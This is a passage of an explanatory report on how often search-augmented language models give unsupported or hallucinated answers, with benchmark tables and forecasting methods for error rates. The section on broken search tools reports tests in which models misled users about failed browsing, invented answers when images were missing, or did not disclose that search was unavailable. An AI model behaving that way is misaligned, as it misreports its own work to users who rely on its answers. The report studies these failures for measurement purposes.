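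The formula treats each answer as a single claim, so for a long report it has to be applied to each claim separately. It counts every answer given when the passages are insufficient as unsupported, even if the answer is true. It also leaves out cases where the model declines to answer even though the passages contain the answer, which will probably be more common in a model trained to abstain more.

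The weakest assumption is that the three numbers don't affect each other. A better search engine may return more passages that look relevant but lack the answer, which could make the model less likely to abstain.

### The same model with and without search

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, put 1,188 questions to nine models, once without search and once with a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times. Half of the questions have answers. The others concern the unknown, assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). These are the results for five of the models:

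| Model | Right answers, without and with search | Abstained on unanswerable questions, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3%, 64.2% | 53.5%, 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8%, 71.3% | 52.0%, 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5%, 71.7% | 53.5%, 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5%, 73.2% | 52.3%, 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2%, 72.5% | 50.0%, 50.5% |

Across all nine models, search raised the share of right answers by 13 points on average. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better with search than the 70-billion-parameter one did without it. Search also cut the gap between the two from 16.5 to 7.1 points, so it can replace much of the knowledge stored in a larger model.

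Xie and colleagues conclude that search makes models worse at abstaining. Abstention fell by about 6 points on average, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for almost two-thirds of the drop. The other eight lost only 2.5 points on average. More seriously, they answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

Google's FACTS tests cover newer models. Cheng and colleagues published separate results for questions answered from memory and questions answered with search. Subtracting the right and declined answers gives the share of wrong ones:

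| Model | From memory: right, wrong, declined | With search: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4%, 22.2%, 1.4% | 83.8%, 11.8%, 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7%, 31.0%, 13.3% | 77.7%, 13.2%, 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5%, 55.5%, 14.0% | 73.2%, 9.9%, 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2%, 34.9%, 1.9% | 63.9%, 23.5%, 12.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0%, 16.4%, 67.6% | 67.9%, 9.6%, 22.5% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of search. Many of the search questions, such as where Yoko Ono's spouse was born, take several steps to answer. But the table shows that models differ much less when they can search. Across the 15 models, scores ranged from 16 to 76 percent on the memory test and from 60 to 84 percent on the search test.

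Search scores also depend on how readily a model declines to answer. Claude 4.5 Opus's share of correct answers was about 11 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but its share of wrong answers was no higher, because it declined almost four times as often. A user who checks every answer might prefer Gemini, while one who can't check might prefer Claude.

Cheng and colleagues made one direct comparison of scores with and without search while building the test. On two-step questions, about half of the final set, the Gemini models of the time scored 30 percent without search and 38 percent with it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84 percent on the whole set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress came partly from having a search tool and partly from models learning to use it well. Searching more often isn't enough, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and GPT-5 averaged 4.3.

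All these tests count right answers, but a right answer may have no support in the pages the model found. HalluHard, the test of long conversations described earlier, did check for support. In the fields that required citations, 46 percent of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims failed the check even with search.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a far lower figure for GPT-5.2 thinking with browsing, where fewer than 1 percent of claims had a factual error in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. One reason for the gap is that HalluHard's questions cover obscure details, while OpenAI used prompts like those of ordinary ChatGPT users. Another is that OpenAI's grading model checked claims with its own web searches, so a true claim with a useless link would pass.

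Medical answers show the same gap between whether a statement is true and whether its cited source supports it. SourceCheckup (2025), an automatic checker, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the pages it cited, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but HalluHard's results suggest that newer models with search still have this problem on hard questions.

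### Does a larger collection help?

A larger collection should raise r, because it is more likely to contain the answer. A collection can also partly replace parameters. In 2021, DeepMind's RETRO model predicted new text about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters by retrieving passages from 2 trillion tokens of text. In 2024, researchers built MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, and found that results kept improving as they enlarged it. Both projects measured text prediction and correct answers, so they don't show whether the retrieved text supported what the models wrote.

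More recent evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave six models four different collections:

| Collection | Right answers | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct response, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 1.2 |
| Noisy web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 3.6 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 1.2 |

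The cost covers the text the model reads and writes, plus a charge for each search. With the noisy pages, the models got almost as many answers right but did much more work to find them.

The live web is by far the largest of the four. Compared with the 2025 Wikipedia, it raised the share of right answers by about 1 point and lowered abstention by almost 4 points. Changes of that size could cancel out. In the formula, the unsupported rate stays at about 16.5 percent if r rises from 0.80 to 0.81 while a falls from 0.30 to 0.26. If r rose to 0.85 instead, a could fall to 0.08 before the unsupported rate increased.

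The collections also differ in age, quality and search engine, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It doesn't measure faithfulness either. A better experiment would give one current model random samples of the same collection to search, from a small fraction up to the whole, and check each claim in its answers against the passages retrieved.

Searching the same collection more often also has limits. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, most of the gain in correct answers came from the first search, and the gains stopped at about seven searches. Abstention kept getting worse as the search limit rose.

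### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated search failures from reading failures. It calls passages sufficient if a reader could give a plausible, definite answer from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the leaflet's wrong sentence about the Eiffel Tower's height record would also be sufficient.

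Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the passages as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels had matched people's on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, only 44.6 percent of questions had sufficient passages. If r were 44.6 percent, and u and a were the same as in the first example, the unsupported rate would be 40 percent.

Raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient passages, but raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

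Adding passages made the models of 2024 abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Gemini could surely have answered some of the questions correctly, so its 100 percent probably reflects how it interpreted the instructions. Still, all three models moved in the same direction. When the passages lacked enough information, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

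The models also correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions whose passages didn't contain enough information. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passages supplied one missing fact and the model filled in the rest from memory. These answers are useful to someone who only wants the fact, but not to a lawyer who has to cite a source.

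Later tests give very different values for a. In the results described earlier, it is about 0.77 for Gemma-4-31B-it on passages with the key information removed, and about 0.98 for GPT-5.5 on HALC-Bench's missing figures. The models tested by Xie and colleagues abstained on only about half of the unanswerable questions. If r is 0.8 and u is 0.97, values for a of 0.50, 0.77 and 0.98 give unsupported rates of 12.4, 7.0 and 2.8 percent. These values come from different tasks as well as different models, and it is easier to notice that one requested number is missing than to realize that "the capital of Georgia" has two meanings.

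Instructions can make models abstain more often when a question is unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was acceptable, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while the share of other questions answered correctly fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. Including examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4 percent, with correct answers at 69.6 percent. A developer who cares about unsupported answers would probably accept that tradeoff.

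Joren and colleagues tried a separate program that decides when a model should abstain, based on the model's own confidence and a label for whether the passages are sufficient. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10 percent among the questions they still answered. Training models on examples that said "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

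### Errors that come in with the pages

Retrieved documents can be on topic and still mislead a model. Xie and colleagues had a judge model sort the documents that six models had retrieved for unanswerable questions. Some seemed to support an answer, and others indicated that there wasn't one. When all the sorted documents seemed to support an answer, the models abstained 16 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 99 percent when all of them indicated that there was no answer.

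That gap probably overstates the effect of the documents, because questions that are more obviously unanswerable also bring up more pages stating that no answer exists. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested this directly. They added ten documents per question stating that it had no answer, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the new documents often ranked too low to reach the models, or that misleading documents outnumbered them.

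Outdated pages did little harm in the same study. Replacing the 2025 Wikipedia with the 2018 version lowered the share of correct answers by 0.3 points, but many of the questions came from older trivia sets, whose answers rarely change. Outdated pages are riskier for questions about news. Copilot, for example, based a claim about a current vaccine trial on a 2006 article.

Copied pages can make one source look like several. If three websites republish the same agency report, an answer that links to all three appears to have three independent sources, and any mistake in the report appears in all of them. Answers can also link readers to a copy instead of the original. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, Perplexity Pro linked to republished versions for three of the *Texas Tribune*'s ten excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. Linking to a copy doesn't lower citation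 accuracy, because the copy supports a claim as well as the original does.

When a site is unreliable, reading it more faithfully can make an answer less accurate, because a model that accurately reports a false page repeats the falsehood. This may explain some of the false stories that chatbots repeated in NewsGuard's audits. The Claude 4.5 models described earlier repeated impossible statistics in the same way.

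### Links that don't stand behind the answer

A model can also answer from memory and then attach a link that seems to fit, as in the earlier example of Germany's capital. This is hard to detect from outside, but a large gap between how often a model chooses the right documents and how often it reports them accurately is a warning sign.

Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, found such a gap. They tested models on 47 science questions, each with ten papers, some irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the full papers, while the smaller Gemma-4-31B received only the excerpts that best matched the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the papers supported each claim in the answers.

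| Model | Citations to papers marked as relevant | Claims supported by the cited papers | Claims supported by any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

About 14 percent of GPT-5.5's claims had support in one of the ten papers but not in those it cited. Better citing could fix these, but not the roughly 44 percent of claims that had no support in any of the ten.

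Michaels and Johnson's conclusion that the two large models answered mostly from memory is plausible, but their test can't confirm it. Their prompt asked for a synthesis, which may have encouraged the models to draw their own conclusions. A single judge may also have missed support somewhere in ten full papers, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones. Gemma's answers were also less relevant to the questions, so the large models' answers may have been less supported partly because they attempted to answer more fully.

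Michaels and Johnson gave Gemma a filter that dropped weak excerpts before it wrote an answer and a checker that removed unsupported citations afterwards. The share of claims supported by the cited papers rose only from 74.1 to 75.8 percent, which could easily be chance with 47 questions. Removing a bad citation also leaves the unsupported claim in the answer.

### When the search tool is broken

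If a search tool fails completely, it returns no passages, so r is zero and the unsupported rate is 1 − a. The model can still answer from memory, but the user needs to know that it didn't look anything up.

In December 2025, OpenAI tested how models respond when browsing fails by asking questions that required browsing while every call to the browser returned an error. The share of cases in which the model misled the user about what had happened barely changed, from 9.4 percent for GPT-5.1 thinking to 9.1 percent for GPT-5.2 thinking.

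In a related test from the same report, OpenAI asked models questions about images but removed the images. When the prompt demanded a strict format that left no way to abstain, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 thinking made up an answer 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent under looser instructions. GPT-5.1 thinking made up answers about 34 percent of the time in both versions, so the newer model followed format instructions more closely but was less likely to admit that the image was missing. People who ask for answers in a fixed format can reduce this risk by including an option such as "not found".

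For GPT-6 Astra's system card in September 2026, OpenAI used a different test, with tasks that would normally need a search but no working search tool. A model failed if its final message didn't disclose that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol. The improvement was smaller for the cheapest models, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

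These ratios are for the models without the standard instructions against deception that OpenAI uses in its own products, so failures should be rarer in ChatGPT. The ratios also don't show how common the failures were.

A model can pass the test without abstaining, by admitting that search was unavailable and then answering from memory. The test is also easier than most real cases of failed search, because it is easier to notice that a tool is missing than that a page on the right subject lacks the answer. A tenfold improvement in reporting broken tools therefore doesn't imply an equal improvement in noticing inadequate passages.

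## How can future error rates be forecast, and how did past forecasts do?

In 2023, two well-known AI executives predicted that hallucinations would largely be gone within about two years. They were too optimistic by most tests, although both predictions were vague enough to dispute. Forecasting methods are more careful now but still produce large errors. For example, a curve that assumed error rates halve at regular intervals fitted three successive Claude models well, but would have missed the next year's rate by a factor of two. A model's general ability has also been a poor predictor of how closely it follows a document.

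### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He didn't name a test, so whether he was right depends on which one you choose. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 0.7 percent on Vectara's short news articles in August 2025, which many people would accept as "largely eliminated". But the forecast was wrong about AI answers in general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed 26 percent of the tasks in Google's FACTS document test that December, and the broadcasters' audit found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of news answers.

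Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in New Delhi the same month, but two reports of his remarks differ. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he expected to get the hallucination problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman* (Basheer, 2023) reports that he promised a fix, perhaps within a year or two, which is a much stronger claim and was wrong.

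The milder version of the forecast had a deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the end of that period was o3, which made false claims about as often as GPT-4o when both could browse the web. GPT-5 thinking lowered the rate from 12.7 to 4.5 percent in August 2025, two months after that period ended. The rate of invented references had already fallen by the deadline, from 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 38 percent for GPT-4.1, though whether that counts as "much, much better" is subjective. Altman's claim that by then "we won't still talk about these" is easier to judge, because OpenAI itself published a paper on why language models hallucinate in September 2025.

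In April 2024, a former Google researcher predicted that AI hallucinations would be solvable within a year (Fortune, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, 2024). No error rate could show whether this forecast was right, because a problem can be solvable without anyone having solved it.

The sceptics were right that the errors would persist, but their forecasts were harder to prove wrong. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." That forecast has no deadline, so it can never be confirmed, though a model that made no errors would refute it. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, expected "some rate" of errors to remain. That has been true so far, but it would be true whether the rate was 10 percent or 0.001 percent.

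Bender also predicted, more specifically, that better models would still fail, probably in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice. This fits the research agents of 2026, whose links nearly always work and lead to relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. She gave no way to measure how noticeable an error is, so her prediction can't be scored numerically, but it describes what happened better than either executive's forecast.

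Surveys of experts can have the same weakness. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence collected the views of 475 researchers for a 2025 report with a chapter on factuality, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Such opinions can be scored only if each person gives a probability that a specific error rate will fall below a given level by a given date.

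### Scoring a probability

Prediction markets produce probabilities. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question in one market came from Bender's remark: *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* The probability of "yes" was 33 percent before one early trade, 5 percent in June 2025 and 8 percent that November.

Traders complained that nobody knew what "fixed" meant. One commenter proposed accepting a reputable report of a 95 percent reduction, and someone asked which older model the reduction would be measured against. In a related market, the same creator set a very hard standard, under which the answer would be no if the creator could copy a prompt and get a hallucination. The definition is also unclear in a later market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, where traders disagree about whether a model that searches and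 cites reliably would count, or only one that answers from memory.

The Brier rule scores a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Under the creator's hard standard, the answer for 2025 was clearly no, so the early price of 33 percent scores 0.11 and the November price of 8 percent scores 0.006. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Suleyman was right would score 0.81.

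You can't tell skill from luck on one question. Suppose some events happen 70 percent of the time, and one forecaster always gives them 70 percent while another gives 60. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.01 per question on average. That advantage would exceed the usual 95 percent margin of error only after about 320 independent questions. Nobody will write that many good questions about faithfulness in a year, so a forecaster's record has to come mostly from other subjects.

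AI forecasters can answer many questions cheaply. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public ranked second on the ForecastBench test in 2024, behind only the best human forecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025. Most of those who had moved ahead were AI models.

### Fitting a curve to past error rates

A forecaster can also extend a past trend. A simple curve for an error rate that falls quickly at first and then levels off is

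e(t) = f + (e₀ − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here e₀ is the error rate at the start, t is the time since then, f is the lasting error rate and h is the halving time. Only the part of the error rate above f halves. If a model family starts at 16 percent, with f = 4 percent and h = 6 months, its error rates at six-month intervals are 16, 10, 7 and 5.5 percent.

The lasting rate could come from a real limit of the models, a judge's false alarms, or mistakes in the test. Theory doesn't supply a value for it. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts that some errors are unavoidable but argues that they can be too rare to matter.

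Three measurements at equal intervals are enough to calculate f:

f = (e₀ × e₂ − e₁²) ÷ (e₀ + e₂ − 2e₁)

For 16, 10 and 7, this gives 12 ÷ 3 = 4 percent, as it should. But if sampling error changed the 10 to 10.5, the answer would be 0.9 percent, and if it changed the 10 to 9.5, 5.4 percent. A half-point error in one measurement can therefore determine whether a problem appears to be disappearing or to have nearly stopped improving.

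#### What two points can prove

It is easy to extrapolate too much from a short trend, such as the one in OpenAI's browsing results. The share of incorrect claims was 12.7 percent for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 4.5 percent for GPT-5 thinking, released on 7 August. The rate fell by a factor of 2.8, or 1.5 halvings, in 3.7 months. Assuming it can keep falling towards zero, that implies a halving every 2.5 months. At that pace, the rate would have halved another 5.2 times by the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reaching about 0.1 percent.

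Two points fit many other curves equally well:

| Assumed lasting rate | Halving time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 months | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1.8 months | 2.0% |
| 4% | 0.9 months | 4.0% |

All three curves fit both measurements exactly, so their forecasts differ only because of the lasting rate that the forecaster assumed. The choice of starting model matters almost as much. GPT-4o had nearly the same rate as o3 but came out earlier, in May 2024. Starting from GPT-4o with no lasting rate, the halving time is 9.8 months and the forecast for September 2026 is 1.8 percent, about 15 times the equivalent forecast from o3.

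OpenAI published a rate of 4.2 percent for Astra, but on a different test that may measure errors about the model's own capabilities, so none of the four forecasts can be scored against it. The rate's close match with the last row of the table is a coincidence.

#### A forecast on a single test

Vectara's August 2025 list allows a fairer test, because one judge scored every model on the same articles. The error rate was 17.4 percent for Claude 2 (July 2023), 10.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and 4.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). A curve through the first and last rates halves every 8 months, assuming there is no floor below which errors stop falling. It gives 8.9 percent for Claude 3 Opus, which is within sampling error of the measured 10.1 percent.

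The same curve predicts an error rate of 2.0 percent for August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, released that month, had a rate of 4.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A forecast of no change from 4.6 percent would have been far closer. The first three models' results gave no sign that the curve would miss. The two intervals between those models are almost equal, so the formula for f can be applied, but it gives −12 percent, which is impossible.

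Claude later improved on FACTS, so the flat stretch may be due more to Vectara's easy articles or its judge's false positives than to a limit of the models.

A good way to forecast is to fit several curves to the results of earlier models, use them to predict the results of later ones, and keep the curve that predicts best. The research group Epoch AI chose between curves this way in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which looked at four measures of general ability. Three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and a straight line fitted the fourth best. For error rates, "no change" should always be one of the candidate curves.

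### Putting several tests on one scale

Test changes break most long series, but a statistical model can sometimes join the pieces. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of e ÷ (1 − e). An error rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 10 percent has −2.2. A typical model is

log-odds of error = test difficulty − test sensitivity × model faithfulness

Each test has its own difficulty and sensitivity, and each AI model has one faithfulness score that applies to every test. A computer finds the difficulties, sensitivities and scores that best fit all the published rates. This works only if some models have results on more than one test.

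The simplest version assumes that every test is equally sensitive. GPT-5 thinking made 4.5 percent incorrect claims in its own system card and 1.1 percent in the GPT-5.2 card, according to Aigazine's copy. These rates are −3.06 and −4.50 in log-odds, so the second test was easier by 1.44. GPT-5.2 thinking made 0.8 percent incorrect claims on the easier test, or −4.82 in log-odds. Adding 1.44 gives −3.38, which is an estimated 3.3 percent on the first test.

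With that conversion, part of the two-point forecast can be scored. Assuming no lasting rate, the curve from o3 to GPT-5 predicts 1.4 percent for GPT-5.2's release in December 2025. The converted figure is more than twice that, and rounding in the published rates could move it only between about 2.9 and 3.7 percent. For answers with a major error, the same method predicts 0.9 percent, and the converted figure is 3.8 percent. The fast decline of mid-2025 did not continue, at least for the next four months. This check is rough because GPT-5 is the only link between the two scales.

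A test's sensitivity to progress also matters. The blog post *User Says* points out that GPT-5 barely beat GPT-4o on Vectara's list, although OpenAI reported 45 percent fewer errors. On Vectara's old test, GPT-5 had an error rate of 1.4 percent and GPT-4o had 1.5 percent, a difference of 0.07 in log-odds. In OpenAI's browsing test, the difference between GPT-5 thinking and GPT-4o was 1.15. Either Vectara's test was insensitive at such low rates, or the two tests measure different abilities. Claude improved greatly on the same articles, so the test could detect progress when error rates were higher. Telling the two explanations apart would require results from many models on both tests.

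### Forecasting the parts separately

Another approach is to forecast search, reading and abstention separately and combine them with the formula for unsupported answers from the section on retrieval. Suppose a forecaster expects that, in a year, the search will find enough information for 85 percent of questions, the model will use it faithfully 98 percent of the time, and it will abstain 60 percent of the time when the information is missing. The forecast is then

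0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 7.7 percent

Varying one part at a time shows which guess matters most:

| Part | Plausible range | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds enough | 80% to 90% | 9.6% to 5.8% |
| Model uses it faithfully | 97% to 99% | 8.6% to 6.9% |
| Model abstains when it should | 40% to 80% | 10.7% to 4.7% |

In this example, a forecaster should spend the most effort on abstention. Abstention is hard to predict because it depends on a developer's training choices and can change direction within a year, as it did on AA-Omniscience. The method can still show why a forecast failed. If the overall rate is right only because two wrong guesses cancelled out, the errors will be visible in the separate parts.

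### Does faithfulness follow general ability?

Developers release new models every few months, and testers measure their general ability long before anyone checks their citations. If faithfulness followed ability, those early scores would be a cheap way to forecast it. The method is

log-odds of error = a + b × ability

The forecaster estimates a and b from older models, then applies them to newer ones. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a similar approach, which they called observational scaling laws, to predict models' performance on complex tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks.

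Epoch AI publishes a suitable measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on this index, o3 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150. On OpenAI's browsing test, 12.9, 12.7 and 4.5 percent of their claims were incorrect, respectively. The error rate barely changed over the first 18-point gain in ability, then fell by 65 percent over the next 3 points. A line through the first two models predicts an error rate of 12.7 percent for GPT-5, far above the actual 4.5 percent.

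Google's FACTS document test covers more models. This table puts the index beside the share of answers that failed:

| Developer | Model | Ability index | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140.3 | 30.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 25.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 31.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 144.3 | 45.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 146.9 | 38.2% |
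| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Opus | 149.6 | 37.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 54.4% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 63.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 149.8 | 50.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.1 | 45.3% |

Seven of these models came out by August 2025. The best-fitting line for those seven is

log-odds of failure = 3.071 − 0.02357 × index

Raising the ability index from 140 to 150 lowers the expected failure rate only from 44 to 39 percent, and the index accounts for just 3 percent of the variation in failure rates among the seven models.

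The four later models provide a test. For comparison, two simpler forecasts use the average of the developer's earlier models (including Claude 4 Sonnet, at 43.9 percent) or its previous model of the same type:

| Later model | Forecast from index | Forecast from developer's average | Forecast from previous model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.4% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 38.2% |
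| GPT-5.1 | 38.7% | 49.5% | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.8% | 44.6% | 45.2% | 37.9% |
| Average miss | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 9.5 points | – |

A model's developer was a slightly better predictor of its error rate than its capability was, but four models are too few to settle which method is better. The index did well on the two Claude models, but its forecasts all fall between 37 and 40 percent while the actual rates range from 31 to 50 percent, so it can't identify which new model will be unusually good or bad. Guessing the average of the seven earlier models, 42.1 percent, for each new model misses by an average of 6.8 points.

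Training choices are the most likely reason for the differences between developers. Google's three models span 13 points of ability but fail at similar rates, while o3 failed more than twice as often as the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's models failed less often as they became more capable, so ability may matter more when a developer's training methods stay similar. Ability certainly matters for very small models, which misread even simple texts.

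Differences in settings can also make the comparison misleading. Epoch AI's entries for GPT-5.1 include a run at high reasoning effort, and a model that reasons less in the document test may behave quite differently. Trends also differ between developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A forecast for one company should therefore give extra weight to that company's own models.

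### Is falling pretraining loss an early sign?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that changes before a model has learned to answer questions. This measure, pretraining loss, shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(probability) over every token in a text. A token given a probability of 50 percent contributes 0.69 to the average, and one given 25 percent contributes 1.39, so a lower loss means better prediction.

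*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use this loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the loss values for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these values. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the slower pace, the typical probability that a model assigns to the right token rises by about 2 percent a year, and at the faster pace by about 17 percent.

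The estimated size of the change depends on the fit. METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. If so, the fast pace may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's set of unseen code is small and that a change in how models split text into tokens may have affected the older scores.

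This loss would have been a poor guide to errors in search-based answers. Mowshowitz points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the large drop in false claims from o3 to GPT-5. Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149.

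Loss may be more useful for forecasting what models get right from memory, since pretraining supplies most of their knowledge. In the biomedical test described earlier, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both invented 36 percent of references, and the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between them. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 invented 15 percent. The match is striking, but it consists of one flat stretch and one drop, and GPT-5.5 also had different training after pretraining.

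Testing GPT-4.5 would help check this, because Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's. If loss largely determines how often a model invents references, GPT-4.5 should also invent about 15 percent of them on the same passages. A much higher rate would suggest that later training produced most of GPT-5.5's improvement. Loss would be an even more relevant indicator if it were measured on reference lists instead of code.

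### Which indicators are worth following?

A good indicator uses the same questions and judge over time, measures whether sources support claims, and is hard for developers to train for. The ranking below puts relevance to faithfulness first, because even a perfectly stable measure of something else can't signal a change in faithfulness.

| Rank | Indicator | Stability | Relevance | Resistance to gaming |
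|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People checking old and new models on the same private documents | High | High | High |
| 2 | FACTS document test, version 2 | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | Vectara's current summary test | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Developers' own error rates | Low | High | Low |
| 5 | Invented references from memory, on a fixed list of passages | High | Low | Low once the list is public |
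| 6 | Epoch's ability index | Medium | Low | High |
| 7 | Pretraining loss | High | Low | Medium |
| 8 | Invented references in papers and court filings | Low | Low | High |

The first indicator doesn't yet exist as a regular series, but producing one wouldn't require a huge sample. With about 430 answers from each of two models, a tester would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent. Detecting smaller changes, or changes at lower rates, would take more answers.

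FACTS ranks above Vectara's test because it covers more kinds of request and uses two judges from different companies. Some or all of each test's material is private. Developers' own rates are unstable, but they rank fourth because they come closest to how people use the products. They would be much more useful if each new system card also included the previous model's rate on the previous test.

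Counts of published fake references and court cases come last because they depend heavily on how many people use AI and how many errors others catch, though they are a good measure of harm.

### A question with a clear answer

Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, once asked which company would lead a chatbot leaderboard on 12 December 2025. The question named the column to read, gave a rule for ties and promised further instructions if the leaderboard changed. A question about faithfulness also needs protection against a new judge or new documents. One solution is to forecast a ratio between two models in the same table:

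At noon UTC on 15 December 2027, will Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard list a model with a hallucination rate no more than half of GPT-5.5's?

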